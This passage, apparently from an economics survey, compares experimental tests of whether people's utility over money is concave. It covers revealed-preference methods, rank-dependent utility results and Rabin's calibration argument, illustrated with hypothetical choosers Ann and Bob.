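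Real choices rarely satisfy the inequalities exactly, so Demuynck and Hjertstrand allow for errors in how people perceive prices. Their program minimizes a weighted sum of the width of the range and the squared errors in the logarithms of prices. They applied it to data that Choi and others published in 2014, in which 1,182 members of a representative Dutch panel each chose from 25 budgets with two equally likely outcomes.

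| Weight on a narrow range | Median lower bound | Median upper bound | Median width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 1.18 | 1.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |

These estimates are lower than the value of 2 or more that economists often assume when they calibrate models. With a weight of 0.9, the mean was 0.61, about twice the median, because a few people were extremely risk averse. The last two rows put so much weight on narrowness that the program allows larger errors to make CRRA fit, so their narrow ranges are not evidence for CRRA. Even with almost all the weight on small errors, the average error was around 21% of the price, and it rose to 28% with almost all the weight on narrowness.

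The method also assumes that utility is concave, since it does not allow the index to be negative. Its bounds show how concave a person's utility is only if that assumption holds. Ann's discrete index between $16 and $38.50 is −0.02, but the program could only treat a choice that showed this as a mistake about prices.

### Dropping concavity

The equation for the slope holds at a person's best choice, but it can also hold at their worst one. Concavity rules this out, which is why most tests of expected utility with budgets assume it. *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty* (Polisson, Quah and Renou, 2017; journal version 2020) avoids the problem by comparing amounts instead of slopes. The test uses a grid made from zero and every amount the person chose. The person passes if each amount on the grid can be given a utility, with larger amounts getting higher utilities, so that every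 choice is at least as good as every affordable combination on the grid and strictly better than those that would have left money over.

In the example that failed, the grid consists of $0, $10, $15, $25 and $30. In round 1 the person could have had $15 on both sides with points to spare, or $25 on tails alone. In round 2 they could have had $30 on heads and $10 on tails with points to spare. The other affordable combinations add nothing, so the conditions are

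u(30) + u(10) > 2u(15)
u(30) + u(10) ≥ u(0) + u(25)
u(25) + u(15) > u(30) + u(10)

Utilities of 0, 2, 3, 5 and 5.5 satisfy all three. The choices are therefore compatible with expected utility, though not with concave utility.

A grid is enough even though the person could have chosen anything on the budget line. Suppose utility jumps at each amount on the grid and is flat in between. Any affordable combination then gives no more utility than the grid combination just below it, which the person can also afford. Polisson and colleagues show that the steps can be smoothed into a continuous, increasing function under which every observed choice is still optimal. This function may be strange, with steep climbs just before the amounts the person chose.

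They also built a version that requires concavity, meaning that slopes between neighboring amounts never rise. It checks more points on each budget line. Both versions allow for error with an index that the economist Sydney Afriat proposed in the 1970s. An index of 0.95 gives a 5% allowance, so a choice only has to be as good as the options that cost at most 95% of what the person spent.

The next table gives the results of the Berkeley experiment. The third column shows how many people made choices that could come from at least one consistent preference that favors more money.

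| Chances | Allowance | Any consistent preference | Expected utility | Expected utility, concave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even (47 people) | 10% | 81% | 64% | 49% |
| Even (47 people) | 5% | 68% | 38% | 21% |
| 1/3 and 2/3 (46 people) | 10% | 80% | 39% | 24% |
| 1/3 and 2/3 (46 people) | 5% | 63% | 26% | 11% |

At the 5% allowance, 30 of the 93 participants fitted expected utility, but only 15 fitted it with concave utility. At 10%, the numbers were 48 and 34. So at each allowance, about 15% of the participants fitted expected utility only if their utility was allowed not to be concave. A researcher who assumed concavity would have rejected expected utility for these people, even though only concavity failed.

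The gap measures how much worse the model fits when utility is assumed to be concave. This puts a rough upper limit on how many people in this sample showed clear signs of non-concave utility while otherwise following the model. It doesn't show that 15% of people have tastes like Ann's, because more noisy choices will also pass a rule that allows more functions, and the steep climbs described above could come from a careless person with concave utility.

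### What the allowance hides

Bob's utility is linear, so a good test should blame expected utility and not concavity for his choices. Three rounds with a fair coin are enough:

1. Tails costs 1.25 times as much as heads. Bob buys $16 on both sides when he could have had $36 on heads alone.
2. Heads costs 1.25 times as much as tails. He buys $36 on both sides when he could have had $16 on heads and $61 on tails.
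3. Heads costs 1.5 times as much as tails. He buys $61 on tails alone when he could have had $16 on heads and $36 on tails for less.

Under expected utility, the first two choices together imply that u(16) + u(36) is at least u(0) + u(61), while the third implies the opposite. No utility function, concave or not, can fit all three choices. But the alternative in round 3 costs 60 of the 61 points in the budget, so a 5% allowance removes the contradiction and Bob passes.

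Uneven chances make it easier to find people whose choices fit rank-dependent utility but not expected utility. In the Berkeley experiment, 15 of the 46 people who faced chances of one third and two thirds showed this pattern at the 10% allowance, while nobody who faced even chances did.

A third asset also makes the test stricter. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2021) simulated people who chose at random but never bought a dominated combination, meaning one that is worse than another affordable combination whatever the person's attitude to risk. At the 10% allowance, more than 80% of these simulated people fitted expected utility with two assets, but just over 20% did with three. When the simulated people instead had logarithmic utility and strong probability weighting, all of them passed at the 5% allowance with two assets and none did with three.

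Polisson and colleagues had reported a reassuring 13% for random choosers with two equally likely assets and a 10% allowance. The difference probably arises because their random choosers could buy dominated combinations within the allowance, whereas those of Dembo and colleagues could not.

Dembo and colleagues gave 168 students in California 50 budgets with three assets, each equally likely to pay out, and compared the students with 956 people who had chosen from budgets with two assets. Neither test requires the utility function to be concave.

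| Assets | Allowance | Never clearly dominated | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 10% | 65.0% | 63.4% |
| Two | 5% | 49.9% | 46.4% |
| Three | 10% | 48.2% | 36.9% |
| Three | 5% | 28.0% | 16.1% |

"Never clearly dominated" means that some preference that always rejects dominated combinations fits the choices within the allowance. Most failures happened at this stage. Buying more of the more expensive of two equally likely assets is dominated, because swapping the two amounts would give the same lottery for less money. Neither a curved utility function nor probability weighting can explain that choice. The revised *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) reports that at the 5% allowance, about six times as many people failed at this stage as passed it and then failed expected utility. No standard model describes the choices of most of the three-asset group well,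 so the question of whether their utility is concave hardly arises.

### Why convex stretches are hard to see

When choosing from linear budgets, people whose utility steepens over some range tend to avoid amounts in that range, since they can do better by moving money out of the flat part and into the steep part. Their choices therefore provide little information about the slope of utility in that range, and more data does not fully solve this problem.

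Suppose Ann spends a budget on payoffs for the two sides of a fair coin, and each payoff must be between $1 and $38.50. Whenever the more expensive side costs less than twice as much as the cheaper one, she buys the cheaper side up to $16, then the other side up to $16, and then more of the cheaper side. Someone with a concave utility function whose slope is 0.04 up to $16 and 0.02 beyond it would make the same choices.

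Ann's choices fail the concave test only at larger price differences. When tails costs three times as much as heads and she has 22 points, she buys $16 on heads and $2 on tails. When tails costs 2.5 times as much and she has 38.5 points, she buys $36 on heads and only the minimum $1 on tails. If her utility function were concave, the first choice would mean that its slope at $2 is at least three times its slope just above $16. The second would mean that its slope at $1 is at most 2.5 times its slope at $36. Utility would then have to be steeper at $36 than just above $16, which is impossible for a concave function. The violation is small, and a concave function fits both choices with a 5% allowance.

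### Who is more risk averse

Researchers can also use budget data to rank people by risk aversion without measuring anyone's utility. *Nonparametric comparative revealed risk aversion* (Heufer, 2014) uses Yaari's 1969 definition, by which one person is more risk averse than another if the second would accept every gamble that the first would accept in place of a sure amount. Heufer shows that the preferences revealed by two people's choices are enough to make this comparison. For example, if Bob chose a sure $20 over a gamble and another person chose the same gamble over the $20, Bob could not be the less risk averse of the two. The method ranks people but gives no numerical index of risk aversion, and Demuynck and Hjertstrand note that the comparison is sometimes inconclusive.

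Heufer's *Stochastic Dominance and Nonparametric Comparative Revealed Risk Aversion* (2011) derives a condition that budget choices satisfy exactly when they are compatible with risk aversion, in the sense of respecting second-order stochastic dominance (preferring more money and disliking mean-preserving spreads). Most people in the Berkeley data came close to satisfying it, and Heufer could compare the risk aversion of most of them. The condition doesn't presuppose expected utility, so it does not test whether utility is concave. Bob would satisfy it perfectly if the chances were even.

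### Trading a prize against its probability

In the experiments described so far, the probabilities are fixed and people choose the prizes. Andreoni and Harbaugh (2009), in *Unexpected Utility*, let 88 people in San Diego choose both. In one round, people used a slider to choose a prize of up to $20 and its probability, and each extra percentage point of probability lowered the prize by 25 cents. If they didn't win, they got nothing from the gamble.

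A risk-neutral person maximizes the probability times the prize, which on any such budget means choosing the midpoint, here a 40% chance of $10. Someone who chooses a better chance of a smaller prize is risk averse in this setting, and the experimenter can see that without fitting a utility function. By this measure, 60.2% of people were risk averse over gains, meaning that at least half of their 14 choices were on the cautious side. Chance would produce a similar share. When Andreoni and Harbaugh sorted people by their attitudes to both gains and losses, they could not reject the hypothesis that the four groups had formed at random.

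Under expected utility, the measure tests the same property of utility as Bruner's prize-or-nothing lotteries, so Ann passes this test too. If the lowest prize were $1, she would never choose a larger prize than a risk-neutral person would.

Bob does the opposite in the $20 round. He overweights small probabilities, so he picks about a 27% chance of $13.25 and looks risk seeking.

The design also tests expected utility itself. Under expected utility, the prize a person chooses should not depend on the price of probability, which affects only the chance of winning they can get. Over one set of budgets, the price of probability rose twelvefold and the average prize fell from $4.22 to $3.53. Andreoni and Harbaugh consider this change too small to matter in practice, though it was statistically significant. Probability weighting of Bob's kind predicts that the prize should rise when the price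 of probability is high, because people would then be buying small chances, which they overweight. The data showed no such rise. Andreoni and Harbaugh suggest that earlier studies found probability weighting because they used certainty equivalents, which are open to the certainty effect.

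## Testing concavity and testing what follows from it

Ann's utility is not concave, but she passes both Bruner's test and Andreoni and Harbaugh's. Both tests check a property that every concave utility function has, and her utility function has it too. Goeree and García-Pola claim that most earlier tests without a fitted formula share this weakness.

### What a pass and a failure prove

A direct test checks inequalities that are together equivalent to concavity over the amounts used, usually by comparing the slopes of utility on either side of each amount between the lowest and the highest. A test of an implication checks a condition that must hold if utility is concave but can also hold if it isn't.

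If a person follows expected utility and makes no mistakes, failing either a direct test of concavity or a test of one of its implications proves that their utility is not concave. Passing a direct test proves that utility is concave over the amounts used, but a person can pass a test of an implication without having concave utility.

An implication of concavity can become a direct test of it if the implication has to hold in every case. *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2026) proves that utility is strictly concave if and only if the lowest chance of winning at which a person would accept a bet is greater than loss/(loss + gain) for every starting amount and every pair of stakes. If Ann had $16 and could lose $15 or gain $5, she would want a 92% chance of winning, which is above the benchmark of 75%. If she had $21 and could lose $5 or gain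 $17.50, she would accept a 12.5% chance, which is below the benchmark of 22%, so her utility is not strictly concave. An experimenter who offered her only the first bet would have no reason to doubt that it was.

Even a direct test checks utility only at the amounts used, which is why Ann can pass the spread test with other prizes. But utility between two neighboring amounts can't fall below the lower one's utility or rise above the higher one's. In a standard sequence of n steps, an irregularity between two neighbors therefore covers at most 1/n of the total rise in utility.

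### Do the earlier tests check only implications?

Goeree and García-Pola write in a footnote that existing tests "typically exploit an implication of concavity" and do not test it directly. Their examples are the discrete Arrow-Pratt index, the trade-off method and L'Haridon and Vieider's certainty equivalents.

The claim is correct for a single certainty equivalent, which checks one inequality, but several certainty equivalents for the same two prizes can test concavity directly. L'Haridon and Vieider's students valued chances of 1/8 to 7/8 of winning €20. Under expected utility, the seven answers and the two prizes are nine amounts equally spaced in utility, so utility is concave over them if the steps in money never shrink. With the study's average estimates, the first step is about €4.90 and the second about €1.70, so the typical student would fail. L'Haridon and Vieider instead attributed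 this pattern to probability weighting.

The claim is wrong about standard sequences and bisection. Both methods compare each step with the next, which is a direct test of concavity at amounts determined by the person's own answers. The test is still direct even though those amounts differ from person to person.

The way researchers have classified people does give Goeree and García-Pola's claim some support. If utility is concave, steps never shrink more often than they grow, but a sequence whose steps grow twice and shrink once also passes the majority rule that Johnson and colleagues used. Abdellaoui and colleagues used the area under the utility curve, which is at least half the total for every concave function but also for Ann's, which is not concave. Both groups could have tested concavity directly with their data, but they tested an implication of it instead.

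Whether the discrete index tests concavity or only something that follows from it depends on which intervals the experimenter measures. One index checks one inequality, and Baillon and L'Haridon proved that utility is concave if and only if the index is never negative on any interval. A few intervals that cover the whole range may not be enough. Ann's index is 0.039 from $1 to $21 and zero from $21 to $38.50, so she passes on both, although her utility steepens at $21, where the intervals meet. Overlapping intervals avoid this problem. In a standard sequence, each middle amount is the preference midpoint of its two neighbors, so calculating the index between every such pair of neighbors is the same as comparing all the steps.

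The next table compares the four tests for people who make no mistakes.

| | One certainty equivalent | One discrete index | Standard sequence | All spreads of one lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Certainty equivalent with the mean | Distances from the midpoint to the ends of the interval | Each step in money with the next | Lottery with each spread that empties a middle prize |
| A pass proves | Concavity over three amounts | Concavity over three amounts | Concavity over the whole sequence | Concavity over all the prizes |
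| A failure proves | Utility is not concave, or expected utility fails | The same; with the robust version, utility is not concave | Utility is not concave | Utility is not concave, or expected utility fails |
| Requires expected utility | Yes | Yes, except for the robust version | No | Yes |
| Ann | Passes from $1 to $38.50, fails from $16 to $38.50 | Passes from $1 to $38.50, fails from $16 to $38.50 | Passes with large steps, fails with smaller ones | Fails |
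| Bob | Passes with even chances, fails with a 10% chance of $38.50 | Passes | Passes | Passes in two of the six sets |

The entries for the robust index and the standard sequence assume that the person follows a model such as rank-dependent utility and that the gauge amounts lie outside the range being measured.

### How often a random answerer passes

Someone who picks an amount at random between a lottery's two prizes passes a certainty-equivalent test with probability equal to the chance of winning the larger prize. They pass 50% of the time when that chance is 1/2, 12.5% when it is 1/8, and 87.5% when it is 7/8. A random midpoint passes the test for one discrete index half the time.

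Direct tests are harder to pass by luck than Johnson and colleagues' majority rule, which random answers pass half the time. Random answers pass a four-step standard sequence about 4% of the time and three rounds of bisection about 6% of the time. They pass the spread test with four prizes 25% of the time, and each additional prize halves that probability.

Goeree and García-Pola found that 30% of pairs were consistent with concavity. That is only slightly more than 25%, so we can't conclude from it alone that 30% of people have concave utility.

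Stricter tests also reject more people whose utility is concave. Someone with concave utility who makes a mistake in a quarter of their choices passes 56% of the time with four prizes, about twice as often as a random chooser. With six prizes, they pass only 32% of the time, but still five times as often as a random chooser. Passing the six-prize test is therefore stronger evidence for concavity than passing the four-prize test, but failing it is weaker evidence against concavity.

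### What choosing a spread refutes

If someone prefers a spread to the original lottery, their utility is not concave, or they do not follow expected utility, or both. The choice doesn't show which assumption fails, or whether both do. Researchers call the two assumptions together a joint hypothesis. Repeating the choices with different probabilities helps to separate people like Ann from people like Bob.

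Goeree and García-Pola's most consistent subjects are therefore the most informative about concavity. Sixteen people made the same pair of choices in at least five of the six sets, whereas we would expect only one or two of 72 random choosers to do so. Of the sixteen's pairs, 25.0% were consistent with concave utility and 68.8% with utility that is neither concave nor convex. The group is small, but probability weighting like Bob's doesn't explain their answers, since he makes the same pair of choices in only three sets.

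Chew, Karni and Safra (1987) proved in *Risk aversion in the theory of expected utility with rank dependent probabilities* that, under rank-dependent utility, a person dislikes all mean-preserving spreads if and only if their utility is concave and their weighting function is convex. A convex weighting function has a slope that never falls as the probability rises. It is pessimistic because it never gives a chance of winning more weight than its probability.

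Both conditions are needed because there are two ways to make a spread small. If the middle prize has a small probability, moving that probability to the outer prizes changes the weights almost in proportion to the probabilities, except near 0 and 1. The choice then depends almost entirely on utility, so a person who always rejects such spreads must have concave utility. If the three prizes are close together, a smooth utility function is almost straight across them, and the choice depends almost entirely on the weighting. To reject these spreads as well, the person must have a convex weighting function. *Concave/convex weighting and utility functions for risk* (Wakker and Yang, 2021) shows that classical results of this kind do not require continuity or differentiability.

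The result changes for a fixed list of prizes, because an experimenter cannot shrink the gaps between them. *Risk Aversion over Finite Domains* (Baccelli, Schollmeyer and Jansen, 2021) studies when one person is more risk averse than another over a finite list of prizes. If the second person is risk neutral, the paper's theorem implies that the first still needs concave utility to reject every spread, but no longer needs convex weighting. In a rescaled version of the paper's example, the prizes are $1, $4 and $9, and a person with square-root utility gives an even chance of the better prize a weight of 0.53. This person overweights every chance of winning but still rejects every spread.

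The spread test can therefore establish concavity even under rank-dependent utility, as long as the person rejects the spreads at all probabilities, not just one set of them. An experimenter could approximate this by giving the middle prize only a small probability, away from the ends of the scale. But the two lotteries would then be almost identical, and people would have little reason to choose carefully.

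### Is risk aversion a behavior or a curve?

Under expected utility, a person's choices are risk averse exactly when their utility curve is concave, so "risk averse" can describe either. Under rank-dependent utility the distinction matters, because a person can make cautious choices without having a concave curve.

Chateauneuf, Cohen and Meilijson (2005), in *More pessimism than greediness*, work out how much pessimism is needed to make up for a curve that is not concave. Greediness is the largest ratio of a slope to an earlier slope, which for Ann is 0.02/0.01, or 2. Pessimism is how much a person exaggerates the odds against winning, taken at the probability where the exaggeration is smallest. A person is monotone risk averse if they dislike every spread that widens all the gaps between outcomes, and this holds if and only if their pessimism is at least as great as their greediness.

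Suppose someone has Ann's utility but weights a chance p of the better outcome as p/(2 − p), which doubles the odds against winning. An even chance then gets a weight of one third, so this person values an even chance of $16 or $38.50 at $25.17, compared with Ann's $28.50. Since pessimism equals greediness, they value no lottery over these amounts above its mean, and they would pass every certainty-equivalent test even though their utility is not concave. They would still take the $21 spread in the fourth of Goeree and García-Pola's sets, as Chew, Karni and Safra's theorem allows.

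The condition is simpler for people whose utility is concave and differentiable. According to *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015), they never prefer a lottery to its mean if and only if they are weakly pessimistic, meaning they never overweight a chance of winning. In 2021, Baccelli and colleagues described finding the general condition, when utility need not be concave, as a longstanding open problem.

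Wakker (2025), in *The History of Prospect Theory for Risk and Its Future for Ambiguity*, defines risk aversion by behavior. The paper traces the theorem linking risk aversion to concave utility under expected utility back to Alfred Marshall in 1890. The behavioral definition applies whatever model people follow, even if they follow none. It also covers an insurer's question of whether a customer will pay more than the expected loss.

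Allais, and later Yaari, objected to using one function for both satisfaction from money and attitude to risk. The case for testing behavior also rests on this objection. Someone who values each extra dollar less than the last might still enjoy risk. Wakker describes a similar objection from psychologists, who found it odd to explain feelings about risk by feelings about money.

The drawback of the behavioral definition is that "risk averse" is ambiguous unless the researcher says whether the weak, monotone or strong sense applies.

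Curvature has the advantage of staying the same when the probabilities change. Wakker (1994) divides attitude to risk into diminishing marginal utility and an attitude to probabilities, and gives a way to measure the first independently of the second. This helps an adviser who regards a client's probability weighting as a mistake and wants to correct for it.

*What is Risk Aversion?* (2016) questions both the usual account of risk aversion and accounts that completely separate attitudes to risk from utility. If a risk function is independent of utility, attitudes to risk seem to have nothing to do with what people want. The paper instead defines utility over chances as well as outcomes, so a person can simply want to avoid a risk.

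It seems better to reserve "risk aversion" for behavior and to call the curve "concave utility". Bob would pay to avoid a coin flip, so it would be strange to say that he isn't averse to that risk just because his utility is a straight line. This also limits Goeree and García-Pola's theorem that a person is risk averse if and only if they reject the spreads of one lottery. Bob rejects both spreads in the fourth set but prefers one in the first, so no single set can show whether people like him are risk averse.

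### From small bets to large ones

Concavity also implies a link between choices at very different stakes. In *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, Rabin (2000) concludes that if people follow expected utility, with a concave utility function over their total wealth, and refuse a small favorable bet at every level of wealth, they must also refuse some extremely favorable large bets. The general theorem is in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*.

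Suppose such a person always refuses an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11. The argument has four steps:

1. The next $11 must add no more utility than the last $10 did. On average, each of the next 11 dollars is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as each of the last ten.
2. Since the slope of utility never rises, a dollar gained when the person is $11 richer is worth at most 10/11 as much as one gained when they are $10 poorer.
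3. The person refuses the bet at every level of wealth, so the value of a dollar falls by at least one eleventh with every additional $21. After $1,050, it is worth less than 1% of its original value.
4. Adding up these shrinking values shows that even an unlimited gain is worth no more than $231 would be if every dollar kept its current value. Losses become more painful at the same rate, so a loss of $168 outweighs any possible gain.

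Rabin's more exact calculation reduces the $168 to $100. He also shows that a person who always refuses to risk losing $100 for an equal chance of gaining $110 would refuse to risk $1,000 for an equal chance of gaining any sum, however large. He considers such refusals absurd and concludes that the curvature of utility cannot explain why people refuse small bets. He favors loss aversion, the tendency to mind losses more than equal gains, as the explanation.

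This matters for all the tests at laboratory stakes. A person with logarithmic utility and a total wealth of $50,000 would pay about a third of a cent to remove the risk from a coin flip between $1 and $38.50. Any noticeable premium for a bet of this size is therefore hard to reconcile with a plausible utility function over total wealth. Rabin even argues that expected utility fitting laboratory choices better than expected value does is evidence against expected utility, because the theory predicts that people will be almost risk neutral in the laboratory.

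Critics have questioned the premise about small bets. Rabin described the theorem as assuming nothing about utility except that it is increasing and concave. But Gelman (2005), who likes the paper, points out that the key assumption is about preferences, namely that people refuse the small bet over a wide range of wealth. Monti, Grant and Osherson (2005) describe other objections in *A note on concave utility functions*: researchers can hardly check how people would choose if they were far richer, and the economist Stephen LeRoy doubted that most people refuse such small bets.

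Rabin also gives a version that assumes the small bet is refused over a smaller range of wealth. If someone refuses to risk $100 for an equal chance of gaining $105 whenever their wealth is below $350,000, then at $340,000 they will refuse to risk $4,000 for an equal chance of gaining $635,670. Monti and colleagues reply that it isn't clear what people would do in that position, since anyone so cautious about $100 might well be frightened of losing $4,000.

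Other economists have argued that expected utility need not apply to total wealth. If people evaluate only the income from a bet, refusing the same bet at different levels of wealth does not show how quickly their utility flattens. Rabin's defenders answer that evaluating gains and losses separately from wealth already departs from expected utility and is the central idea of prospect theory. Tests that use lottery prizes measure utility over those prizes, so Rabin's argument does not show whether that utility is concave.

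Abandoning expected utility may not avoid the problem, because *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* shows that similar arguments apply to many of the alternatives.

### Bets at a single level of wealth

Monti and colleagues looked for a prediction that does not require people to imagine being richer or poorer. Suppose a person is indifferent about accepting an even chance of gaining $20 or losing $10. Under expected utility, the gain and the loss then change utility by the same amount. If utility is concave, losing $20 lowers utility at least twice as much as losing $10, and gaining $10 adds at least half as much utility as gaining $20. The person should therefore refuse to bet $20 to win $20 if the chance of winning is below two thirds, and accept a bet of $10 to win $10 if the chance is above two thirds.

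In general, for a gain g and a loss l, with g at least as large as l, the critical chance is g/(g + l). Concavity implies this prediction, but passing the test does not prove concavity.

Ann fails the test if she starts with $16. She is indifferent about an even chance of gaining $12.50 or losing $5, so if her utility curve were concave, she would risk $5 to win $5 whenever her chance of winning was above 71%. But she needs an 80% chance, because the first $5 she could win falls in the flat part of her curve.

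Monti and colleagues tested 51 students at Rice and Princeton with hypothetical bets. The students first named the smallest gain for which they would risk a given amount on a coin flip, and then the largest loss they would risk for a given gain. These answers set an upper and a lower limit on the lowest chance of winning at which they should accept a bet with equal stakes. One student needed a gain of $11 to risk $10, and would risk at most $6 to gain $10. This implies that the student's lowest acceptable chance for a $10 bet with equal stakes is at most 52% and at least 63%, which is impossible. The students later named their lowest acceptable chances directly.

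| Stake | Students whose limits contradicted each other | Students whose answers all fitted the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 22 of 51 | 7 of 51 |
| $200 | 31 of 51 | 4 of 51 |
| $1,100 | 35 of 51 | 1 of 51 |

Forty-six students contradicted themselves for at least one stake, and none matched the prediction for all three. Monti and colleagues concluded that the results conflict with the classical theory.

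The 46 people who contradicted themselves are weaker evidence against concavity than they seem, because the test leaves some people no room for error. Suppose a person minds each dollar lost twice as much as each dollar gained, and utility is otherwise straight. This utility curve is concave, with a bend at the person's current wealth. The person would need a gain of $20 to risk $10 and would risk $5 to gain $10, which were the median answers at the smallest stake. Both limits are then exactly two thirds, so a small mistake would produce a contradiction about half the time. If these contradictions were independent across the three stakes, about 45 of 51 such people would contradict themselves at least once.

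The stronger evidence comes from mistakes in one direction. At $1,100, the upper limit was on average significantly below the lower one. At $10, 37 students accepted a bet whose chance of winning was 95% of their own lower limit, which concavity would have led them to refuse.

These mistakes do not show whether concavity or expected utility is wrong. Bob also fails the test, although his utility is linear. Because he gives an even chance a weight of 0.42, his coin-flip answers put both limits at 58%, but he would need a 65% chance of winning to accept a bet with equal stakes. At $1,100, 40 students, like Bob, named a chance above their upper limit. At $10, the more common error was to name a chance below the lower limit, which Bob would never do.
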